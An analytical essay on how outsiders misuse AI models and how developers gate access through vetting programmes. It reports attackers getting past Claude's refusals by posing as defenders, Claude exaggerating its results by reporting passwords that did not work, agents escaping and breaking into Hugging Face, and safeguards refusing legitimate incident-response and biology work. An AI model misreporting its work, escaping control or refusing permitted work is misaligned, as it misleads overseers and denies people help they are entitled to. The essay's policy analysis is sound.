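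Restricting access to the evidence for a claim makes it harder to check, which matters more for important claims. A developer that says its model or method is too dangerous to share is asking people to take both the danger and its reasons for secrecy on trust. OpenAI faced that complaint over GPT-2, and by the time of GPT-4 its commercial interest in secrecy was much larger. Alexanian said that readers found the DNA paper more convincing than earlier warnings about AI and biology because it contained data. A gatekeeper can preserve some of that credibility by giving access to qualified sceptics as readily as to people who already accept the claim.

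## What have outsiders done with AI models built for other purposes?

The gatekeeper in Geneva can turn away an outsider who asks for sensitive data, but most people who misuse AI don't have to ask, because companies sell access to their models or give the models away. An outsider can open an account and violate the company's terms, download an open-weight model and ignore its licence, or hack a developer or one of its suppliers.

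### Customers who break the terms

In November 2025 Anthropic reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The group succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a handful of decisions. The attackers had falsely claimed to be doing defensive security work.

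Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to help with attacks, but the false story helped the attackers get past that training. Staff noticed suspicious activity on the accounts and shut the campaign down, but the attackers were already inside some of the networks. Several security researchers complained that Anthropic had not published the technical evidence they needed to check its account. Anthropic also admitted that Claude had exaggerated its results, sometimes reporting passwords that didn't work.

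Other attackers have since adopted the same way of working. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and stole technical details of a drone's vision system. A French-speaking activist, apparently working alone, took about 140,000 records from a platform for managing political campaigns, some of which included people's political opinions. The activist ran the operation for a month using access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, so the traffic blended in with theirs.

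Anthropic's ordinary terms also forbid weapons development. Engineers in northern Yemen nevertheless used Claude in place of human programmers to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, and hid its purpose. Claude's safeguards blocked many, but not all, of their requests. A freelance team in Russia used Claude to work on a swarm of attack drones designed to pick targets, including people, without a human decision. Months earlier, Anthropic had given up its Pentagon business rather than allow autonomous weapons.

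OpenAI's cases include more ordinary crime. In August 2026 it described a network, probably in Cambodia, that used ChatGPT to run investment, romance and gambling scams. The scammers mentioned victims who had lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI couldn't verify the losses, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI reveals how criminals used ChatGPT to run scams* (2026). Some of the scammers may have been victims too, since their conversations referred to detention and attempts to escape, and the threat of losing an account won't deter someone working under duress.

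Propaganda is another common use. Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns* describes an Iranian operation that invented seven journalists and got almost 100 articles published or syndicated in about a dozen outlets. The operators also wrote political comments that few people responded to, and their internal reports seem to have exaggerated the results. OpenAI rated a separate Russian operation aimed at Latin America five on a six-point impact scale, the highest rating of any campaign it has disrupted.

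In September 2026, Google's researchers had not yet seen attackers use a fully autonomous system against real targets, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). By November they had found one, which looked for software weaknesses and exploited them without a person directing each step, Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks* reports. The system was associated with activity against French media, entertainment and education websites, according to Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*.

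### What a company can still do about a customer

Anthropic's biology cases illustrate how much control a developer keeps over its customers. In one, a researcher outside the United States exchanged thousands of messages with Claude while planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's filters blocked this kind of work on its stronger models, so the researcher used two of the weakest. Anthropic judged that these models gave mostly clerical help.

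In another case, somebody asked Claude for help with a grant application for work to make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The filter blocked the request. Anthropic traced it to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where the company doesn't offer Claude. The company banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days and later rerouted biology questions to other companies' more permissive models.

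Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists intended harm. They broke its rules on where people may use Claude, and some hid their identities or described their work vaguely. Their research was dual-use, and Anthropic could see only what they typed. Its filters mostly let through two projects on toxins and venoms because it had designed them to keep novices away from known weapons, not to judge original research by experts. Anthropic concluded that only vetted users should get such capabilities, which raises the problem of how to vet them.

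Companies do publish some counts:

- **Hacking:** Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for breaking its rules on cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds had used Claude to make offensive tools such as malware, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026).
- **Biology:** Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with hostile states' institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science.
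- **Networks:** by October 2025 OpenAI had reported disrupting more than 40 networks since February 2024.

These counts, like the known insider cases, don't measure the rate of misuse, and a rise could just reflect better detection. Anthropic says its published examples are the most notable and novel cases, not typical ones. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) notes that misusers increasingly combine several companies' models, so each company sees only part of such an operation.

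The companies are also reporting on themselves, and they benefit from looking vigilant. Google announced its November findings in *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), a post that also promoted a Google security product. However, Anthropic admitted that a banned platform came back within days, and this unflattering detail gives some reason to believe the rest of its account. Outsiders can confirm parts of these reports when victims come forward, but only the companies have the logs.

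### Models that anyone can download

Meta's licence for Llama, its family of open-weight models, prohibited military use. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at an institute under the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted an early version of Llama for military intelligence work. They called the result ChatBIT and described it in a June 2024 paper.

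Meta said that the Chinese army's use of its models was unauthorised, but it could not close an account or take the model back. It could have sued for breach of the licence, but it would have needed a Chinese court to enforce a judgment against military researchers. The practical harm may have been small. The researchers trained ChatBIT on only 100,000 military dialogues, and nobody has shown publicly that the army used it. Meta also argued that one outdated American model hardly mattered to a country spending so heavily on its own AI. Even so, the licence did not stop the people it was meant to exclude. Days after the Reuters report, Meta said it would exempt US defence and security agencies from its ban on military use of Llama.

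Some AI models have licences that allow any use, including R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. An army or a spyware company that runs R1 breaks none of DeepSeek's rules, so its use would count as misuse only if it was meant to cause harm.

Newer evidence concerns criminals and spies who prefer open-weight models because no company monitors their prompts. Gizmodo's *Silicon Valley’s AI Agent Push Has Been Paying Off* describes UNC6508, Google's name for a group, apparently aligned with China, that spies on American academic, medical and military research institutions. Google's researchers saw suspected UNC6508 activity in which the group ran an open-weight model on its victims' cloud computers. This gave it free computing power and hid its prompts from the companies that monitor commercial models (SiliconANGLE).

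Evidence of this kind is scarce because people can run these models privately, without the developer seeing what they do, which is also why the models are attractive. Google learned what UNC6508 was doing by studying compromised networks. Anthropic found a Chinese defence researcher who ran a private model alongside Claude while building software to plan attacks on air defences. The software's default scenario had 12 targets in Taiwan. Anthropic would not have seen this work if the researcher had used only the private model.

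A developer can still act on its purpose before release, by leaving dangerous material out of the training data or deciding not to publish. After release, users can cheaply remove the safeguards inside a model, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary*. OpenAI took this into account before it released open-weight models in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues trained a version of the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, as they report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). This version still performed worse than o3, which OpenAI already sold and which fell below the company's threshold for high risk. Other open-weight models came close to the trained version in biology, so the researchers judged that the release would add little.

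That is a sensible test, but OpenAI ran it on its own model and compared a single release with what was available that summer. If every developer reasons that its model adds only a little to what is already free, the capability available for free can still grow quickly. The Centre for Future Generations points to a related weakness. In 2025 Anthropic treated its newest model as potentially dangerous enough to need extra protection against misuse in weapons development, while DeepSeek gave away one that scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure weapons risk, so the two models may not have been equally dangerous, but no one was required to check whether they were.

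### Breaking in

Only security protects a developer from a break-in, whatever its mission and terms. In 2023 an outsider got into OpenAI and took details about GPT-4, according to The Indian Express. OpenAI said the hacker had reached only Slack channels open to the whole company. The New York Times revealed the intrusion in 2024 and reported that executives told staff and the board but not the public or the FBI, because no customer data was involved and they believed the hacker was a private individual. Leopold Aschenbrenner shared his memo about Chinese spying with directors after this break-in.

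Two security firms reported getting further in 2026. In July, three researchers from Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees. From there they reached some internal systems, including OpenAI's main code repository. They told OpenAI, which thanked them and said it had taken steps to prevent similar attacks.

In late October a start-up called Cathedral Systems said it had hacked into Anthropic and read Slack channels where staff discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic confirmed that someone had accessed data, which it said included business contacts and basic account records. The two accounts don't directly contradict each other, since Anthropic said only what the data included. Cathedral gains publicity from its more serious claim, while Anthropic was preparing to sell its shares when it gave the milder account.

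Hacktron and Cathedral both announced what they had done. A foreign intelligence service could probably do at least as much and would not announce it. OpenAI knew about the 2023 intrusion, but it took more than a year to become public. No one has claimed that the intruder in any of the three cases took a model's trained parameters.

Outsiders can also try to reach a developer's models through its suppliers. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal group that compromised a company that evaluates or uses AI models and stole its access keys. The group then attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, hoping to reach an unreleased version of Claude. It tried more than a dozen routes, all of which failed, but the stolen keys worked for models already on sale, and the group used those models in further attacks. Even a developer that secures its own systems depends on the security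 of every firm it trusts with early access.

People can also copy some of a model's abilities without breaking in, by training another model on its answers, which AI developers call distillation. Google (2026) reported frequent attempts by private companies to copy its models this way. Anthropic says the only misuse in its September report that involved its most capable models, the Fable or Mythos-class models, was a case of distillation. The copy might not refuse requests that the original would, and the original developer can't control who uses it.

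### How much did the models add?

Many of these people could have done some of the same things without AI. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) separates three things a risk assessor should find out: whether a model can help with a harmful task at all, how well it performs compared with other methods, and whether anyone uses it that way. Threat reports are mainly evidence of use. Goldstein and Sastry, one of whom worked at OpenAI, note that such evidence is selective.

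For hacking, the companies mostly describe gains in speed and scale. John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, said in November that most attackers were still exploiting known, unfixed weaknesses, only much faster and in greater numbers. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* describes Anthropic's hacking cases as cheaper attacks rather than new ones. One exception is attack code that Google reported in May, the first it had found that exploited a previously unknown flaw and that it believed was developed with AI. Google may have discovered it in time to prevent a large attack.

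Cheaper attacks still matter, because more people can afford them. Anthropic goes further and argues that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers, citing the lone activist. That is plausible, but Anthropic can't observe what the activist would have managed without Claude. Nor do skilled people need less help only because they are skilled, as some of its other cases show:

| Outsiders | What they already had | What Claude did | Outcome |
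| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Engineers in Yemen | Weapons hardware, relevant expertise and free autopilot software | Wrote, reviewed and tested guidance software | One guided rocket test, apparently a failure |
| Suspected members of ShinyHunters, a criminal group | Stolen login details and experience of extortion | Nearly all the work in a 34-hour theft | Login tokens for more than 40 organisations |
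| Bird flu researcher | A credible institution and probably virus samples | Data analysis, planning and editing, on weak models | Research still at an early stage |
| Applicant for a poxvirus grant | An infectious disease laboratory with high-containment facilities | Drafted the whole application in about an hour | Unknown |

All the entries come from Anthropic. In each case Claude replaced labour that the outsiders could probably have supplied or hired, which suggests that it saved them time more than it gave them new abilities. Saving time can be decisive in hacking, where defenders are racing to repair a flaw. It probably matters less for the rocket, which still had to work in flight. But with Claude's help, the engineers in Yemen gained flight-simulation tools that no longer depended on it, so Anthropic's ban could not take those tools away.

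An experiment can estimate a model's contribution better than case reports can. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) describes a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. Between June and August 2025, participants attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use leading language models and the internet, while the other could use only the internet.

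The main result was that the models made no detectable difference. About 5.2% of the group with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group without it. Only nine people in the whole trial completed them, so it could easily have missed a real effect in either direction. The group with AI did better in four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded against 55%, but even that narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. When the researchers pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have hindered the novices somewhat or more than doubled their chances.

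The trial is good evidence that in mid-2025 a chatbot did not turn beginners into competent virologists within a few weeks. It supports the sceptics who argued, after the drug-design experiment, that laboratory skill is harder to acquire than information. But the models it tested are now well over a year old. Anthropic says its tests clearly placed its 2025 models below the level at which they could help a skilled person with dangerous biology, but that it can no longer give that assurance about its current models.

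The trial's participants also differed from the users in Anthropic's biology cases, who were mostly working scientists with laboratories and don't need a chatbot to teach them how to grow cells. These scientists might gain more from a model that can suggest which experiment to try next, or less because they already know. No comparable trial has measured how much current models help such scientists.

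## Does an affiliation or a job title show that a user can be trusted?

The people who could do the most harm with an unrestricted model often have the best reasons for wanting one. A virologist needs help with viruses, and a firm that tests its clients' defences needs attack code. OpenAI and Anthropic have responded with vetted access, giving a less restricted model only to people or institutions they have checked. Much of the checking concerns an applicant's employer or profession. Attackers have already fooled Claude by claiming to do defensive work, so vetted access is useful only if applicants must support their claims with evidence.

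### One model with two sets of safeguards

In September 2026 Anthropic released a single model under two names. Claude Fable 5.1 went on general sale with safeguards that block certain work in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards in those fields, and only vetted individuals and organisations can use it directly (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the same split for version 5.2, which was out by late November. Because both products are the same model, what a customer can do depends on who Anthropic thinks the customer is.

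Security specialists apply through Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), which has three tiers:

- **Defense Access** is for work such as analysing malware or checking whether a reported flaw is real. Individuals can apply with a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, and organisations give their registration details. Anthropic aims to decide within two days.
- **Red Team Access** is for authorised attacks that look for weaknesses. Only organisations can apply, and each can give access to up to 75 people.
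- **Specialized Access** is for testing systems such as power grids and transfers between banks, with up to 25 users. Anthropic reviews every application together with the US government.

All three tiers forbid extortion, mass destruction of data and damage to the physical world.

OpenAI's cybersecurity programme, now called Daybreak, began in February with automated identity checks, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. It has two tiers, Blue and Red. Individuals normally get only Blue. They must be at least 18, pay for a plan, pass an identity check and protect the account with a physical security key. Red is for organisations, and OpenAI relaxes refusals in its newest large model, GPT-6.2 Astra, only for them. Paying doesn't guarantee approval for either tier.

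In biology, OpenAI relies even more on checking the customer. The *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a model trained not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, with vetted access as the "primary safeguard". The model should still refuse malicious requests that would help someone make a weapon, but OpenAI doesn't give it the automated monitors that block unsafe answers to ordinary customers. Vetted customers mainly gain a model that refuses less. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 solved 53% of a set of laboratory troubleshooting problems, against 44% for the ordinary GPT-5.5, but did slightly worse on virology (51% against 54%).

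Applicants for GPT-Rosalind must show that they do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against insider threats and have named someone responsible for oversight. For a separate programme that gives biologists fuller use of its general models, OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks for a research purpose "consistent with the applicant's institutional mission". That test would catch a haulage company that wanted help with viruses, but it would do little to stop a malicious university scientist, whose institution's mission covers almost any research, or a front company, which can write whatever mission it likes.

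After admission, both companies monitor what customers do. Anthropic requires customers in its cyber programme to let it keep their data, for 30 days by default with Mythos models, so that people can review what its automated systems flag. Customers who are already exempt can remain so. OpenAI uses automated classifiers and, in some set-ups, specialist reviewers, and its biology customers must report any misuse within 24 hours. Both companies can cut customers off at their discretion. Individuals can also lose access to Daybreak if they remove the security key from their account.

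### What an affiliation proves

Anthropic's reviewers don't accept a job title without checking it, and a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. A testing firm can qualify with an industry accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a published software flaw. An in-house team must describe its employer's security programme and provide evidence such as professional certificates, conference talks or a redacted test report. This evidence is much harder for a criminal to fake than a title, because it comes from years of work under a real name.

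An affiliation also gives the developer someone else to hold responsible. An employer can discipline a user, and colleagues may notice odd behaviour. But an affiliation doesn't show what the user intends. Linwei Ding, for example, was a Google engineer when he copied the company's files.

When a developer approves an organisation, it also gives access to people it has never checked. In Anthropic's two upper tiers, an approved organisation can add only members of the team it named, and it must attest that it runs background checks. On a Team plan with Defense Access, every user gets the looser safeguards whatever their job, including any dishonest employee.

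### How the Select Agent Program clears people

US law on dangerous pathogens doesn't let an institution vouch for its own staff in this way. The CDC and the Department of Agriculture run the Federal Select Agent Program, which covers several dozen pathogens and toxins, including the bacterium that causes anthrax. To hold any of them, an institution must register, name a responsible official and accept inspections.

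Separately, the FBI checks every person who will have access. The law bars several groups, including people convicted of serious crimes, fugitives, users of illegal drugs and, unless they are permanent US residents, citizens of countries that the US government lists as sponsors of terrorism. An approval lasts up to three years. Approved scientists can do this work only in registered laboratories, and one who changes jobs needs her new institution to add her to its registration.

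| | Anthropic's cyber programme | OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind | Select Agent Program |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who checks the institution | Anthropic, with the US government for the top tier | OpenAI | CDC or Department of Agriculture |
| Who checks the users | Anthropic checks the applicant, and the employer answers for the rest | OpenAI checks the applicant, and the employer answers for the rest | The FBI checks everyone with access |
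| What leaves a record | Prompts and answers, with some exemptions | Depends on the customer's set-up | Stocks, and entries to the laboratory |
| What ends access | Anthropic's decision | OpenAI's decision | A government decision that the person or institution can ask to have reviewed |

The biology system has legal force that no company can match. Holding a listed agent without registration is a crime, whereas someone who lies to get access to a model mostly risks losing the account, unless the lie amounts to fraud. The FBI can also search records that private companies can't see.

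Even so, a records check finds only past trouble that somebody recorded. Bruce Ivins, whom the FBI later blamed for the anthrax letters, kept his laboratory access for years after these checks began in 2003. The continuing suitability assessments for the most dangerous agents are meant to catch problems that a records check misses.

An AI developer can supervise approved users more closely than a biosafety officer can supervise scientists, if it keeps and reads records of their requests. A scientist can take spores from a flask and leave no trace except a door log, but someone who uses a model on the developer's servers has to send the developer every request.

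### A worked example: 10,000 applicants

Suppose 10,000 people apply for a less restricted model and 20 of them intend to misuse it (these numbers are invented). If the developer's check admits 95% of the honest applicants and 10% of the others, it lets in 9,481 honest people and 2 who intend misuse, and turns away 499 honest people.

Now suppose that 1 in every 1,000 admitted accounts goes bad over the following year, because someone steals the login or the user turns to misuse. That adds about 9 bad accounts, for a total of 11. The table shows what happens if the developer changes the check or the supervision. "Better supervision" means measures that halve the number of accounts that go bad after admission.

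| | Honest people turned away | Bad applicants admitted | Accounts that go bad later | Total bad accounts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No check | 0 | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Original check | 499 | 2 | 9 | 11 |
| Stricter check (admits 90% of honest applicants, 5% of others) | 998 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Original check, better supervision | 499 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Looser check (admits 99% of honest applicants, 20% of others), better supervision | 100 | 4 | 5 | 9 |

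The original check is well worth having because it screens out 18 of the 20 people who applied in bad faith. A stricter check would screen out only one more and turn away another 499 honest people. Once the check is this good, supervision matters more. With better supervision, the developer could even loosen the check, turn away 399 fewer honest people than before, and still end up with fewer bad accounts.

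This conclusion depends on the assumptions. If only 1 account in 10,000 were later misused, the developer would have about one such account, and the two admitted applicants who intended misuse would matter more. If 200 applicants intended misuse, the check would admit 20 of them, about twice the number of accounts misused later. The number of bad accounts is also only a rough measure of harm, because a spy who spends months building a false identity may do far more damage than a thief who resells a login. No developer has published the figures needed to settle this.

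Anthropic also lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days. If each attempt gave a dishonest applicant an independent 10% chance, about 8 of the 20 would get in within five attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, because reviewers can notice someone who keeps returning with a new story, but only if they compare applications.

The companies seem to take stolen accounts seriously, as they should after the attacks that used customers' stolen access keys. Anthropic requires Defense Access customers to replace their access keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it will ban long-lived keys and require logins that resist phishing. Its exemptions from data retention are harder to justify in light of those attacks, because without records it can't check what a suspicious user did. Customers have good reasons to want an exemption, since their prompts may describe unpublished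 research or unrepaired flaws in their own systems. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations store the data themselves while its automated monitoring runs on it, but that option wasn't generally available by early December.

### What refusing honest users costs

In July 2026, after OpenAI's escaped agents broke into Hugging Face, the company's investigators needed to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. The safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable, though Hugging Face did not name them.

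The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own computers. In hours, they finished work that they said would usually take days, and no stolen passwords or attack data left their company. Hugging Face said the episode was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models.

It's hard to say how much the refusals hindered Hugging Face. The company didn't report how much time it lost, and OpenAI says Hugging Face had already contained part of the attack and begun reconstructing it with open models when the two security teams made contact. But Hugging Face's business is hosting AI models. A hospital in the same position might have no computers suitable for running an open model and nobody who could set one up.

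Vetted access could have helped Hugging Face, since OpenAI's programme had been open for months, but only if the company had got approval in advance. Even a two-day review is too slow when attackers are moving through a company's systems over a weekend. Both developers also warn that their models may still refuse approved users' requests. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advises companies to test commercial models on real malicious files before they need the models, and to keep a local model ready.

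Refusals in ordinary use affect a small group of people. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* said in June that the safeguards on Fable 5 would sometimes catch harmless requests and that they triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. Most customers would never notice them, but a biochemist might run into them every day. In August, Anthropic said that Fable models would keep blocking professional questions about biology and drug development because of their dual-use risks.

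Anthropic has since narrowed the safeguards. With Fable 5.1, it reported about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per coding session and 85% fewer interventions on harmless elementary questions about biology and medicine, according to the technology site tbreak. An older, weaker family of models still answers research questions in the life sciences. On one test of scientific work, version 5.2 scored 74.6% as Fable and 75.3% as Mythos. This suggests the safeguards reduce performance very little across science as a whole, though the average is a poor guide to their effect on a researcher whose entire job falls in a restricted field.

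Checks also wrongly exclude honest people. OpenAI admitted that a technical fault in its verification process had led it to remove individual Daybreak Blue users. It asked those it emailed to apply again, but didn't promise to approve them. OpenAI's support staff can't overrule a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. IBBIS, which controls access to the DNA screening data, explains its rejections, whereas honest applicants rejected by OpenAI can't correct an error without knowing what it is.

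### Whom the programmes leave out

Independent researchers can usually get only the lowest tier from either company. A professional who finds software flaws can't apply to Anthropic for Red Team Access on her own, however good her record, but a firm recently credited with finding one flaw can. The rule makes sense if the developer wants an employer to supervise the user, but it excludes some of the people with the strongest public evidence of skill.

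Small institutions face a different obstacle, because organisations with paperwork qualify more easily for the programmes. Anthropic offers a route for small testing firms without accreditation, but they need a business registration at least a year old, public information about their services, two certified testers and a recent piece of work to show. A university laboratory that wants GPT-Rosalind needs a named overseer and controls against insider threats, which a large medical school already has and a small college may not. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* concedes that the company's standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for researchers, but the programme accepts only select institutions that already have service agreements with OpenAI.

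Researchers outside rich countries have the fewest options. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* limits its academic plan to laboratories at US universities, so a foreign university needs a business agreement. Daybreak isn't available in every region. At release, Anthropic limited Mythos 5.1 to certain US organisations, according to eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026). The US government also restricts access. Its export controls interrupted access to an earlier version, Mythos 5, which Anthropic restored to a set of American organisations only after the government approved.

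Developers have practical reasons to start with American customers. They can check American companies against good public records and sue a customer much more easily in an American court than in a foreign one. But criminals also attack banks and hospitals in poorer countries, and a new virus may first appear in a place whose laboratories can't get the best model for studying it.

The usual reply is that partial access is better than none. People outside the programmes benefit from work done inside them, because a repair to widely used software protects everyone who installs it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million in credits for organisations that repair open-source software and test new approaches to security. The company also extended Project Glasswing, which gives selected defenders early use of Mythos, to about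 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Partial access is also easier to justify than open release, which a developer can't undo.

That is a good argument against releasing everything, but a weaker one for turning away an honest applicant, because the developer could admit more people without admitting everyone. Rejected applicants can also run an open-weight model, as Hugging Face did, so refusing them protects the public only to the extent that the restricted model is better than the free ones. That gap will change with each release.

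A better response to exclusion would be to offer applicants with thin credentials a more limited model under closer monitoring. OpenAI already does something similar with GPT-Rosalind. Its Discovery tier, for everyday scientific work, uses an older model with its own safeguards and stricter monitoring than the Research tier, and moving up requires another review. A laboratory in a poorer country could start there and build a track record that matters more than its location, if OpenAI would accept it without a business agreement.
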